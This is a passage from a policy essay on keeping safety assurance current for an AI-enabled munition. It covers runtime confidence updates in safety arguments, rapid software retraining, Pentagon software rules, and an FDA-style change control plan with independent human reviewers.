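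A munition operator might report, "I pressed stop, but I was on the wrong screen." An indicator would have recorded that only if somebody had anticipated it. But reports are voluntary, so an armed force can't use them to calculate how often something happens or to set a threshold. It needs both indicators and reports. The Senate committee's proposed collection of near misses would probably work best if someone outside the operators' chain of command ran it.

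### Cases that update themselves

Researchers are trying to connect such measurements directly to the assurance case, creating a "dynamic assurance case" in which confidence in a claim changes while the system is running. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework, software would reopen a claim for review when confidence in it fell below a set level, such as 0.95. So far they have built only the part used during design, which they demonstrated on a nuclear inspection robot scenario. When the results of their formal checks change, a program rewrites the affected part of the argument.

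In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) ran their method on a simulated car approaching road works. The claim was that the car's detector finds traffic cones. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief in the claim of about 0.956. During the drive, the software examined ten camera frames at a time and counted a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half the cones in it.

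If three frames in a group of ten were violations and the software only added the ten new results to the old ones, belief would fall from 0.956 to 0.955, and nobody would notice. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the violations. In their simulation, belief in the claim dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because some were hidden, and then recovered slowly. A short drive at night left a lot of uncertainty because it provided too little evidence either way.

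This is sensible behaviour for an alarm. But it means the number no longer follows the ordinary rules of probability, so an official shouldn't read 0.80 as "works 80 times in 100".

The simulator has the position of every cone, but the munition's software gets no report when it overlooks an ambulance. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an empty road increases confidence that the detector finds cones. If the same rule were applied carelessly to the munition, 199 attacks with no ambulance would count as 199 pieces of evidence that operators notice ambulances. The software should count only attacks in which there was something for operators to notice.

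*CUBICS* (2026) points out that most monitors report only whether a system has broken a limit, not how likely it is to fail, and that it may be unclear which conditions the system is in. Haze is one example. None of this work involved a weapon or tested whether an operator could stop one. For now, an armed force could let software reopen a claim automatically, but should let only people close it again.

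### Updates in days

Wood and Hamilton (2026) write in *Winning by the Rules* that the war in Ukraine has shown armed forces adapting software and electronic warfare within days. Testing a retrained model can take longer than building the next one, in which case reviewers are always judging a version that is about to be replaced. Delay can also weaken control, because a recogniser trained on signals that have since changed makes more mistakes, which the operator has to catch. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore tell engineers to weigh the risk of not updating as well as the risk of updating. The DoD wants proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

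Wood and Hamilton's remedy is early review, with advisers inside the firms. But each company would decide whether to ask for advice, and the company with the worst software may not ask.

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) put new software rules into effect on 8 September 2026. Its *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) covers everything from office programs to software embedded in equipment. It instructs teams to treat testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates" and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. The Pentagon's preferred process for buying software already requires new releases at least once a year, according to DAU's *Software Acquisition*, though standards for safety-critical software still apply.

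The instruction's safeguards require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. They must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, information an engineer needs to work out what a change has affected.

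Automated tests renew only the evidence about machinery. If releases never wait for anything else, the evidence about people will slowly go out of date. Holding only the changes on the agreed list for further checks would let most updates go out quickly.

American medical regulation offers a way to speed up that gate. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects and risks could be. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Significant changes outside the plan generally still require a new application.

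A plan for the munition might allow engineers to retrain the recogniser on new recordings of radar types that reviewers have already approved. The new model would have to misidentify no more than 1 in 100 civilian radars, locate radars to within 80 metres, and run on its own processor. A standing panel of ordinary operators would then judge 180 recorded attacks, which would take three hours at a minute each. This test would probably reveal a large fall in performance, though it wouldn't replace the original field trial. The update could still reach the front within days. The plan wouldn't cover new target types or changes to the display.

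Someone other than the developers should hold the test recordings and keep adding to them. After 20 rounds of retraining against the same recordings, a model may pass because its developers have gradually fitted it to the test.

The comparison with medicine is weaker in two respects. If an update works, an enemy radar crew will change its signals in response, whereas tumours don't adapt to evade a scanner. The FDA can also refuse a manufacturer's plan, but a defence ministry could write and approve its own plan, then declare every later change to be within it. The independent reviewers should therefore approve the plan itself. Their approval should lapse after perhaps five updates, or as soon as the enemy does something the plan doesn't cover.
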